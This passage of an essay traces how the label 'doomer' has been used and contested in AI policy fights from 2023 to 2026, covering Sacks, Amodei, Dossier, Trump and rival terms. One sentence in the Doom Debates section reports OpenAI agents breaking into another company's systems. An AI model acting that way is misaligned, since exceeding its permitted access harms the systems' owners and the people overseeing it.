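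Sacks's choice of target also puzzled people who followed AI policy. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht observed that safety advocates were perhaps the "most pro-technology camp" among Sacks's opponents, and that populists who wanted to protect jobs from AI should have bothered him more. Leicht suggested that the choice stemmed partly from an old quarrel within Silicon Valley and partly from the safety advocates' own mistakes, including hasty political alliances. If he is right, Sacks's use of "Doomer" reflected whom he had been arguing with more than who most wanted to stop AI.

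The label does not seem to have entered formal policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the administration's main statement on AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's focus on "strengthening safety testing", asked for stricter export controls and transparency standards, and did not mention any attack on doomers. This is only indirect evidence about one document, and the word could have appeared in a later order or memorandum. But many of the people Sacks called doomers had also been asking for stronger safety testing.

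## The reaction to calls for slower AI in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training large models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and the post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for another Anthropic researcher's resignation in February 2026.

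Lichtenberg suspected that timing mattered more than the argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and others had made before. Polls that spring showed that opinion had turned against data centres, so a lot of people were ready to hear something bad about AI. He also described an "availability cascade", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it from others, who believe it for the same reason. True claims spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. The support Coxon got from former colleagues is better evidence, at least of what researchers inside Anthropic believe. Evan Hubinger backed him and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligent system, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

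On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and eventually for countries, including China, to cooperate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

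By 11 September, President Trump had said that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. A few days later, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, put him on speakerphone at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience, though he added that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The Czech daily Hospodářské noviny's *AI je novou frontou kulturní války* reported that he presented calls for regulation as a conspiracy and used words such as "traitors". Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), however, described his administration as quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

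### Heads of AI companies as doomers

Conservative websites quickly applied "doomer" to Coxon's supporters. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) used it for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and for three people who had reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin. The word fits Kokotajlo, who had broadly accepted Scott Aaronson's "Orthodox" position in 2022. Calvin had argued during the fight over SB 1047 that people could support the bill without finding an AI takeover plausible.

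That September, Dossier accused Amodei and his collaborators of trying to create an "AI cartel" and called the campaign for pacing a "doomer assault". Its second article that month divided the doomers into an ideological camp, close to effective altruism, and a corporate camp, represented by Amodei.

The Economist had already counted Amodei among the doomers in 2023. The portrayal of Altman had changed much more. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, accelerationists treated him as the victim of a doomer plot. In 2026, Dossier described him as helping Amodei to install a "duopoly" alongside "allies in the AI doomer world", though it stopped just short of calling him a doomer. The article left out Musk, who had also endorsed pacing even though his company competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have an obvious reason to oppose a duopoly.

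The writer used "doomer" more than twenty times across the two articles and never used "decel", even though the proposal under attack was to slow AI down. One reason may be that slowing down was popular, which would have made "decel" a weak insult. The blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The writer also argued that the doomers did not really want AI to slow down, so "decel" would not have fit.

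### Whether doomers want control

Dossier argues that the fight over AI is really about who will be in charge, though people usually describe it as one between those who want to go fast and those who want to go slow. In its account, doomers say that AI is dangerous enough to need supervision, and they propose outside evaluators from their own social circle in San Francisco as the supervisors. Like Andreessen in his argument about licences, Dossier says that only large companies could afford to comply, and it adds that publishers of open models might have to stop altogether. It argues that the supervisors could then decide which opinions the few approved companies' models may express, much as social media companies decided what users could say about Covid.

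Beff Jezos had said in March 2023 that decels needed slowness to gain power. Dossier repeated the claim that they wanted power but mostly dropped the claim about slowness. The writer was also kinder about their motives than Beff, calling most doomers "genuinely sincere" and denying that there was a secret conspiracy. On this view, they believe that only they can be trusted with AI, which is a more plausible account of people like Hubinger than the claim that they are pretending to be afraid.

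The worry about evaluators is partly reasonable, because if a handful of organisations can delay a new model, it matters who runs them and who their allies are. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a similar case against METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and compared the evaluators with the experts who once advised on online disinformation. Part of its case was that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. That has no bearing on whether METR measures AI systems correctly, though a reader might reasonably want evaluators with a wider range of politics.

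The cartel claim is harder to believe. If a company six months ahead of its nearest rival stops alone for six months, the rival catches up. Pacing protects the company's lead only if the rule also binds the rival, and a rule that slowed only the most capable systems, as the title of Amodei's essay suggests, would let smaller companies catch up. Whether the plan helps incumbents therefore depends on which companies a law would cover and what they would have to pay, and Dossier settled neither point. The writer also accused the doomers of wanting "unilateral disarmament" while complaining that they wanted a deal with China, which would bind both countries.

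The claim that doomers want control fits the ideological camp worst. According to Dossier, the camp's hardcore members would like to halt AI development entirely, and would hand control to their friends only if a halt proved impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run no AI company that would gain if its competitors were eliminated.

thezvi had another reply. If the companies were spreading fear to sell products or win favourable laws, he argued, they would encourage their staff to talk about extinction, whereas in practice cultural pressure keeps current employees quiet and the most worried ones resign in order to speak. Hubinger and Benton weaken this a little, since both backed Coxon in public while working at Anthropic.

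### Who promoted the backlash

Each side accused the other of running a paid campaign. Parker Thayer, an investigative researcher, described Coxon's resignation as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Townhall reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation connected to Moskovitz, and that the fourteenth person to repost his announcement worked for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asked on television whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all." PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) described his exit as one of a series of manufactured panics, along with climate change and Covid. It also quoted a physicist, Andrew Côté, who pointed out that China would like America to stop building data centres, though that is not evidence that China had anything to do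 with Coxon.

Coxon had evidently prepared, since he gave the Wall Street Journal the story in advance. But most people planning a public resignation would think of telling a newspaper, and people who work on AI policy could be expected to repost the article quickly. Townhall admitted that its findings did not necessarily disprove his claims.

On 25 September the newsletter Model Republic published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine predated Coxon's resignation, and each spiked immediately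 after it.

Many of the busiest accounts belonged to an overlapping network with ties to the AI industry and the White House. Johnston named the industry-affiliated political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, along with Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and Alliance for the Future, whose head had fought SB 1047. The White House had joined in by reposting a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concluded that critics who accused safety advocates of a coordinated campaign were running one themselves.

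Johnston's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. People post about large news events without being asked, so a sudden rise in tweets would look much the same if every critic had acted alone. He searched for people making these attacks, which helps identify them but is a poor way to learn how many unconnected people felt the same. An investor who funds a lobbying group and posts angrily about METR may be doing both because of the same opinion. Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams, and from a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

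Near-identical wording would be stronger evidence of coordination than timing, because people rarely write the same sentence independently. Johnston had reported suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026). That is a reason to suspect that some of September's posts were coordinated too, but confirming it would take separate evidence.

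Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he works for the Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog on the AI industry. He opened his article by complaining of his opponents' "less-than-pure motivations". But he also wrote that "a large number of well-funded groups" on his own side were trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, that a well-funded philanthropic network supported them, and that any powerful interest group deserved scepticism.

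The two sides' budgets are hard to compare. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion for the safety side accumulated over years and included university research. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Leading the Future reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, all for political work. Safety donors have probably spent far more in total, but the industry aimed its money more directly at elections.

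### The charge that doomers breed violence

Critics had made a more serious accusation after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Dossier blamed the attack on doomers' ideas. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

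Moreno-Gama's history gives the accusation some support. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Before the attack he told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. PauseAI replied that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within the next 48 hours, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, so the shooting does not support the accusation against doomers.

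Transformer reported that people who followed AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders were delighted. One Reddit user admired the skill of anyone who could "pour a good cocktail in this weather". The article compared these outsiders with people who made a hero of Luigi Mangione after a health insurance executive's murder in 2024. If that comparison is right, much of the applause came from anger at rich executives and had little to do with extinction. But it also suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of the safety movement warning people about extinction before giving them any political outlet for their fear, and that the movement should take up ordinary worries about jobs and surveillance.

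Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, tried to explain how such rhetoric might lead to violence. She argued that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and will support extreme measures to prevent it, because ordinary moral rules seem to matter less. She cited the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The Zizians' leader came out of the rationalist community, though Abrams added that the leader did not represent it. Marc Andreessen had made much the same point in March 2023.

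Abrams mainly criticised the heads of technology companies rather than campaigners. Her examples of apocalyptic talk included statements by Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Altman, who had told the Senate that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world". If such talk causes violence, then Altman, the victim of the April attack, had contributed to it.

The causal claim looks weak given a 2022 poll she cites, in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody, so believing in an apocalypse is by itself a poor predictor of violence. The belief may still matter for a few people already inclined to violence, and Moreno-Gama may have been one of them.

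Abrams wanted AI leaders to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", and she quoted Amodei's call for a sober, fact-based discussion as a model. Two months later, Dossier was calling Amodei a doomer. A researcher who believes AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can avoid lurid imagery, but she cannot make that estimate reassuring without misreporting it.

Some of the violent doomer rhetoric appears to have come from the industry's side. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future, to two X accounts that pretended to be opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911", according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Nobody has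 shown that Moreno-Gama saw the post, but people collecting examples of violent doomers on X that spring might have mistaken the account for a real doomer's. After an earlier episode, in which a contractor used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics, Leading the Future said that a vendor had acted without its knowledge.

### "Decel" turned on Trump

In April 2025, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the accelerationists' other insult, "decel", to Trump, and argued that Andreessen and his allies had harmed their own interests by supporting him. According to the summary in Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, Trump had set off a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. Tariffs can make data centres more expensive because American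 AI companies depend on hardware made abroad, and researchers who leave the country take their skills to rivals.

Trump did not fear AI or want it to slow down, so he was not a decel by Cambridge Dictionary's definition. 404 Media was judging him by results, much as the Luddite Awards had judged Musk. The joke works because accelerationists claimed to care most about the speed of progress, and tariffs can reduce that speed whatever the president intends.

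In 2026 the Trump administration began to slow AI deliberately. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was good enough at finding weaknesses in software to alarm the government. Officials discussed reviewing powerful models before release, though Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. In May the journalist Casey Newton wrote about the change in Platformer under the headline *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He joked that what David Sacks had dismissed as the "doomer industrial complex" now included federal agencies. Newton disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic.

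On 12 June the Commerce Department went well beyond review and barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off access for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its latest models to a small group of partners (The National, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026). Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, remarked that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI were cheering Trump for doing so. Sacks defended the Anthropic order the day after it was issued, but by the end of June he too appeared to disagree with the administration's approach.

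Trump's Commerce Department cut off users' access to two models in a single evening, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that had alarmed opponents of regulation, would not have covered any model that existed at the time. The officials cited national security and did not claim that AI might kill everyone.

### How officials talked afterwards

The administration's vocabulary changed that autumn. On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, including OpenAI and Amodei's Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the agreement was voluntary and covered internal controls and an external auditor. The accord's outside checks resembled the milder part of what Dossier had called a doomer plan.

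In June 2025 the administration also removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing centre, changing it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The new name includes a word that Sacks was using to mock doomers in August 2025, but the word implies only that AI will be extremely capable, and enthusiasts use it as readily as people who fear AI.

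By November, Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, was himself warning of a catastrophe from very powerful AI, though one that governments would cause. A few days after Democrats won control of Congress in that month's elections, he predicted on the All-In podcast that they would create a federal department to approve new models. He expected this to lead to "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reported.

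Some Democrats did want much of what he described. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, had campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. But before the election, two leading Republican senators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were also negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill to let the government block models it considered unsafe. Cruz had called the risk that Coxon described "scary as hell". In the House, a Republican had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow the homeland security secretary to order AI products shut down.

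"Doomer" remained in use in official Washington. In September a CNN headline, reproduced in SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, had one Trump official replying "OK, 'doomer'" to the warnings, although the headline writer may have supplied the pun on "OK, boomer". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, criticised effective altruism by name the same month. On 12 November, at a meeting of Trump's AI task force, of which he is vice chair, he spoke about national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI. By then the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, and Trump had not taken back the word "hoax".

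## How the people labelled responded

### Amodei's refusal

In July 2025 Dario Amodei appeared on the *Big Technology Podcast*, whose host, Alex Kantrowitz, said Amodei was there to "fire back at those who call him a doomer". "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told him (The Singju Post 2025). The reason he gave was his father, who died in 2006 of a disease then curable in about half of cases. Within three or four years the cure rate had risen to roughly 95 per cent. Amodei thought he understood the urgency of AI's benefits better than almost anyone, so he resented the claim that he wanted to slow things down.

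Andreessen had mainly accused people who warned about AI of delaying it. Amodei accepted that delay leads to deaths, but said he was warning about the risks so that companies would invest in safety early and not have to slow down later. He also said that people who cheered for acceleration on Twitter did not seem to care about the benefits and had brains "full of adrenaline". This was a guess about strangers' motives, much like Beff's theory that decels wanted power.

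Near the end of the interview, Amodei used the word himself. "I'm not, but there are doomers out there," he said, meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build AI safely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei called this position "nonsense". In the transcript, Amodei agreed that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and he called only the idea that anyone could logically prove there was no way to make it safe "nonsense".

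Amodei named nobody who claimed to have such a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate, but in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that he meant alignment was difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". Amodei similarly told Kantrowitz that if much more powerful models arrived and companies had only the alignment techniques of 2025, he would want everyone, including China, to stop building them. The two men disagree about whether the techniques will improve in time. Amodei thought companies were getting better at controlling their models with each release, while Yudkowsky thought the field was not on course to succeed.

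Like Scott Wiener during the fight over SB 1047, Amodei applied the insult to somebody else instead of challenging it. The interview led to a sympathetic article about his father, but people kept calling him a doomer, as Dossier did 14 months later after Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. He had said in 2025 that he might one day favour slowing down, but anyone who remembered only his anger could reasonably have concluded in September 2026 that his accusers had been right.

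AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, separates two groups in *What is an "AI doomer"?*: people who think extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices, and people who think it is highly probable. It puts many AI researchers and heads of AI companies in the first group and Yudkowsky in the second. It adds that "doomer" often implies fatalism in other contexts, but that fatalism is rare in the AI debate.

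The page also says the word conflates how likely someone thinks extinction is with when, if ever, they want people to build AGI. The distinction is useful to readers who look the word up, but people who use it as an insult have no reason to look it up. The page acknowledges that no alternative has caught on.

### The search for a better name

People who feared extinction had been changing their own name for years before "doomer" caught on. They adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern look respectable, according to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute. The name also covered ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The post's example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose lead author was Amodei.

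The plan worked too well, because people with no particular interest in extinction could now call themselves AI safety researchers. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, used that title but did not call himself an "AI existential safety" researcher, a phrase others had popularised to restore the narrower meaning. Meanwhile "AI alignment" became the usual term for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing the wrong goals and killing everyone, but its meaning drifted too. A researcher recently told the post's writer that they did "just" alignment and not the "crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, a researcher might have used the two terms the other way round.

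Yudkowsky gave up on the term "AI safety" because he thought it had come to mean short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, and that he associated with the academic left. He replaced it with "AI notkilleveryoneism". The name describes a very low standard, which he meant seriously. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some crucial engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The name was also hard for people working on other problems to adopt. Someone who stops a chatbot from swearing can honestly say that she works on AI safety, but she would sound ridiculous saying that she works on notkilleveryoneism.

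Hardly anyone else wanted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" either. In March 2023, Yudkowsky's institute published a post about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, with the old word in brackets, presumably so that readers could follow (MIRI, 2023). In the forum discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, a researcher called the proposal amusing and thought it suited one area of work, preventing an AI from deliberately killing everyone. But the researcher had no sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about changing language, and usually described the goal in a longer phrase.

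The name "notkilleveryoneism" would be hard for a university to use, and because it is a joke, it makes it harder to convince a senator that you are serious. It also doesn't describe what people disagree about. Marc Andreessen is against killing everyone too, and he would probably take the name as an accusation that he isn't. The name also leaves out catastrophes that some people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship run with AI.

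The best-known critical account of this renaming is Landau-Taylor's (2025) essay for *Palladium* magazine, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He thought that people worried about misinformation and biased algorithms had taken over the terms "AI safety" and then "AI alignment" because they wanted the intellectual authority of the people worried about extinction, who had better arguments and more famous scientists, and that this left "AI Doomers" as the only widely understood name. He apologised for being rude but used the name anyway.

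Landau-Taylor used "doomer" more carefully than Andreessen had, applying it to people who fear extinction and treating Hollywood unions, critics of "AI slop" and opponents of misinformation as separate factions. But his account of stolen names is incomplete if the people who feared extinction widened "AI safety" themselves. He also wrote that the doomers' opponents had coined the word, although the earliest datable uses about AI came from LessWrong readers who shared the fear of extinction. A commenter on LessWrong noted that Landau-Taylor had himself been part of the wider rationalist community for some time.

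Landau-Taylor's main complaint was that the doomers had made AI arrive sooner, so a better name would not have satisfied him. They had spent years telling ambitious people how powerful AI would be. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI months after signing a letter on AI safety at a conference. Landau-Taylor expected the same thing to happen with governments, which would build AI for the military once they became convinced it was the key to humanity's future.

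He also argued that delay helps only if society becomes more competent in the meantime, and he thought American institutions were getting worse. He wrote that slowing down made sense if "you plan to take power personally, and need more time to do it", which repeats Beff's accusation.

His history is an embarrassment for the movement. His claim that nobody can explain why going slower would bring more care is weaker, because slowing down would give people more time to learn how to control AI. He could answer that a decaying government would ignore what they learned, but that argument is about institutions and would be the same whatever the movement called itself.

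A forum contributor to *What's in a name* mentions that Nevin Freeman had looked for an alternative to "doomer" and ended up with "AI prepper", which the contributor didn't think was great. The name would also have recalled the peak-oil doomers, who stored food.

According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, "AI safety" has since returned as shorthand for preventing extinction, around the time the Trump administration and technology companies began to associate it with "wokeness". Early safety work on language models had made this association easier by concentrating on racial and gender bias. Some people have responded by rebranding their work as "AI security".

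### Liron Shapira and "Doom Debates"

Liron Shapira embraced the insult in his branding. He hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, and he invited listeners to an episode in early October 2026 with the words "All aboard the Doom Train!" When Shapira told his guest, the writer Robert Wright, that President Trump seemed to be more behind the doom train, Wright replied that Trump was trying to avoid getting run over by it.

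Shapira also uses "doomer" for his own calculations. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that doomers should be buying puts, options that pay out when share prices fall. Shapira answered with a "doomer DCF". A discounted cash flow (DCF) calculation values a share by adding up the profits its owner can expect, counting distant profits for less. Using a doomer's assumptions, he got a value of about 20 times next year's profits, roughly what investors were already paying for the large American companies in the S&P 500.

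In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, so a company can expect about 20 more years of profits. If those profits grow at the same rate as the investor discounts them, the growth and the discount cancel out, and the company's shares are worth about 20 times its current annual profits. Someone with these beliefs could be terrified of AI and still think shares were correctly priced, and so have no reason to bet against them. Cowen could dispute the assumptions, but he would have little reason to call this answer hysterical.

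In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, an undated article apparently from 2024, Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety community in the San Francisco Bay Area, said he had "never heard of anyone in AI safety" who called themselves a doomer. Shapira seems to be an exception. According to the same article, people do sometimes call themselves doomers, and Landau-Taylor wrote that some had adopted the word because they had nothing better.

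These claims may each be true of different people. Kaplan was describing a community of researchers, who need grants, colleagues and perhaps a senator's attention. Shapira makes a show for the public, where a rude and memorable name helps. Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI, who are about as pessimistic as anyone, have worked on finding substitutes for the word.

"Doomer" has not been reclaimed as fully as "suffragette" was, because too few of the people it targets use it, and it still works as an insult when opponents say it. The technology ethicist Brian Green told TechTarget that using the word signalled membership of the accelerationists. That was too simple even then, since some safety researchers in Berkeley were already using it among themselves, but it explains why someone like Amodei would hear hostility in it. Reclaiming the word also made it easier for opponents to impersonate members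 of the movement. When the "John Doomer" account posted a picture of a rifle in 2026, readers could not easily tell whether a real doomer had adopted the name or an opponent was pretending to be one.

Wright thought podcasts with names like *Doom Debates* were having some effect on the administration, but he gave most of the credit to the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

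### "AI risk denier"

Some people who feared extinction replied with an insult of their own, "AI risk denier". It copies "climate change denier", which suggests somebody who rejects overwhelming evidence, perhaps for money. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion about whether to stop saying "doomer", a commenter recalled a Twitter meme about "AI Risk Deniers" that had infuriated one critic of the movement. The commenter could not find the post again, but thought such critics would defend "doomer" by saying "you started it". Another participant didn't remember seeing "AI risk denier", so it was probably not very common then.

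The main objection to "denier" is that it treats the question of AI risk as settled. One LessWrong commenter, who agreed that AI was a real risk, estimated that climate scientists had trillions of data points and that people forecasting an AI catastrophe had perhaps a hundred. Those figures are guesses, but the evidence does differ in kind, because scientists have measured warming and nobody has observed a superintelligent system.

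Another commenter answered that people were being asked to accept very little. The 2023 statement by scientists and company heads said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The commenter thought it irrational for a well-informed person to disagree.

Both commenters have a point, because "denier" covers more than one belief. Someone who says that AI could not possibly cause extinction is claiming to know a great deal, and it is fair to ask how they know it. Someone who puts the probability at 1 per cent and thinks Yudkowsky's estimate absurd is not denying any measured fact. Calling them both deniers ignores this difference, which is the same mistake people make when they call Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky doomers without saying how their views differ.

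The word "denier" also doesn't fit the accelerationists who provoked it. A climate denier says climate change isn't happening, while Beff Jezos expects AI to transform everything and looks forward to it. People on LessWrong wanted a name for the opposing side that was no more or less respectful than "doomer", and suggested "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs", among others. "AI risk skeptics", which *What's in a name* describes as clear, is much better. It fits Yann LeCun, who could use it for himself without embarrassment, but not Beff Jezos.

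### Positions between the two camps

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually causes harm, but he objected to treating all technology alike. He wanted to speed up inventions that mostly help people defend themselves, as opposed to those that mostly help people attack others, and he called this "d/acc". The "d" stood for "defensive", but he also suggested "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

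His examples included cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software, and tools that help readers check what they see online. These would strengthen an argument the accelerationist bayeslord had made in the March 2023 conversation on Twitter, that releasing AI models widely lets everyone's defences adapt. That argument was weakest on engineered diseases, which good air filters and vaccines made in weeks would help counter.

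D/acc offers less protection against an AI system that is better than people at finding weak points in what they build. Buterin recognised that AI was unlike earlier technologies and wanted people to take unusual care with it, so he did not claim that defensive inventions would be enough. He kept the accelerationists' suffix, which let people who loved technology agree with him without joining a group they were fighting.

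The word "apocaloptimist", a blend of "apocalypse" and "optimist", comes from the subtitle of a 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. It suits anyone who thinks AI could end in disaster but still hopes for something wonderful. Amodei and Jack Clark would both qualify. But an apocaloptimist might support or oppose a pause, so the word is easy to accept and not very informative.

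Rao (2026) takes the most surprising of these positions in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which appeared ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that people who don't hurry make fewer mistakes and finish sooner.

An accelerationist could defend that with arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can release a model in six months with hurried tests or in nine months with careful ones. If hurrying brings a one-in-four chance of an accident that makes the government halt the work for two years, the hurried route takes 12 months on average (6 + 0.25 × 24), three months longer than the careful one.

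The conclusion changes if accidents are rare or governments are forgiving. The argument also would not satisfy someone who thinks the accident might kill everyone, since finishing sooner is not their concern. But it is a good answer to the word "decel", which implies that anyone who supports a slower pace this year wants less technology in the end.

### Mowshowitz's reply to the accelerationists

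The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against the accelerationists' ideas in December 2023, just after *Forbes* had identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. He argued that Beff was content for AI to replace humanity, and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that he and Beff didn't seem to disagree about what would happen, only about whether it would be terrible.

Mowshowitz estimated from surveys that only about 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their profiles held that view. He urged the others to drop the label and say what they believed. The LessWrong post against "doomer" had made the same request of people on the other side.

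Yudkowsky had grounds for his reading of Beff. The *Notes* of 2022 say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not live in human bodies. But Beff also expected conscious minds to win out over unconscious ones. The evidence better supports the claim that Beff would accept a future without human beings than the claim that he wanted them dead. One reader complained that Mowshowitz had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's interpretation of Beff's views and too little on Beff's own text.

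Mowshowitz argued convincingly against the label "decel", pointing out that accelerationists were using it for people more enthusiastic about technology than at least 95 per cent of the public. When the investor Vinod Khosla overlooked this, Mowshowitz answered that nearly everyone worried about extinction from AI strongly favoured nuclear power.

He also warned that framing the choice as "e/acc vs. decel" would fail outside "a particular section of Twitter and Silicon Valley". Elsewhere, accelerationists would face ordinary political opponents who had never been their allies on anything. Polls in 2026 supported his prediction, though anger about data centres probably did more to turn Americans against rapid AI development than the accelerationists' behaviour did.

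Mowshowitz also expected "e/acc" to give way to a different label within a year. He used some labels himself, comparing e/acc to Waluigi, the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games, and calling it the pro-technology version of "Lawful Stupid", a role-playing game joke about characters who follow a principle even when it leads to disaster. According to Mowshowitz, Beff had turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and withdrawn from one with Dan Hendrycks, but had said he would debate the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy.

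### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, with stakes of $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker had been sceptical about an AI apocalypse since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and some of his social media posts had annoyed Alexander. Pinker declined on 26 September in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and set out four arguments instead. Alexander had answered with his own open letter by 8 October, and Pinker published a long reply in November.

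Pinker argued, among other things, that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes something like omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

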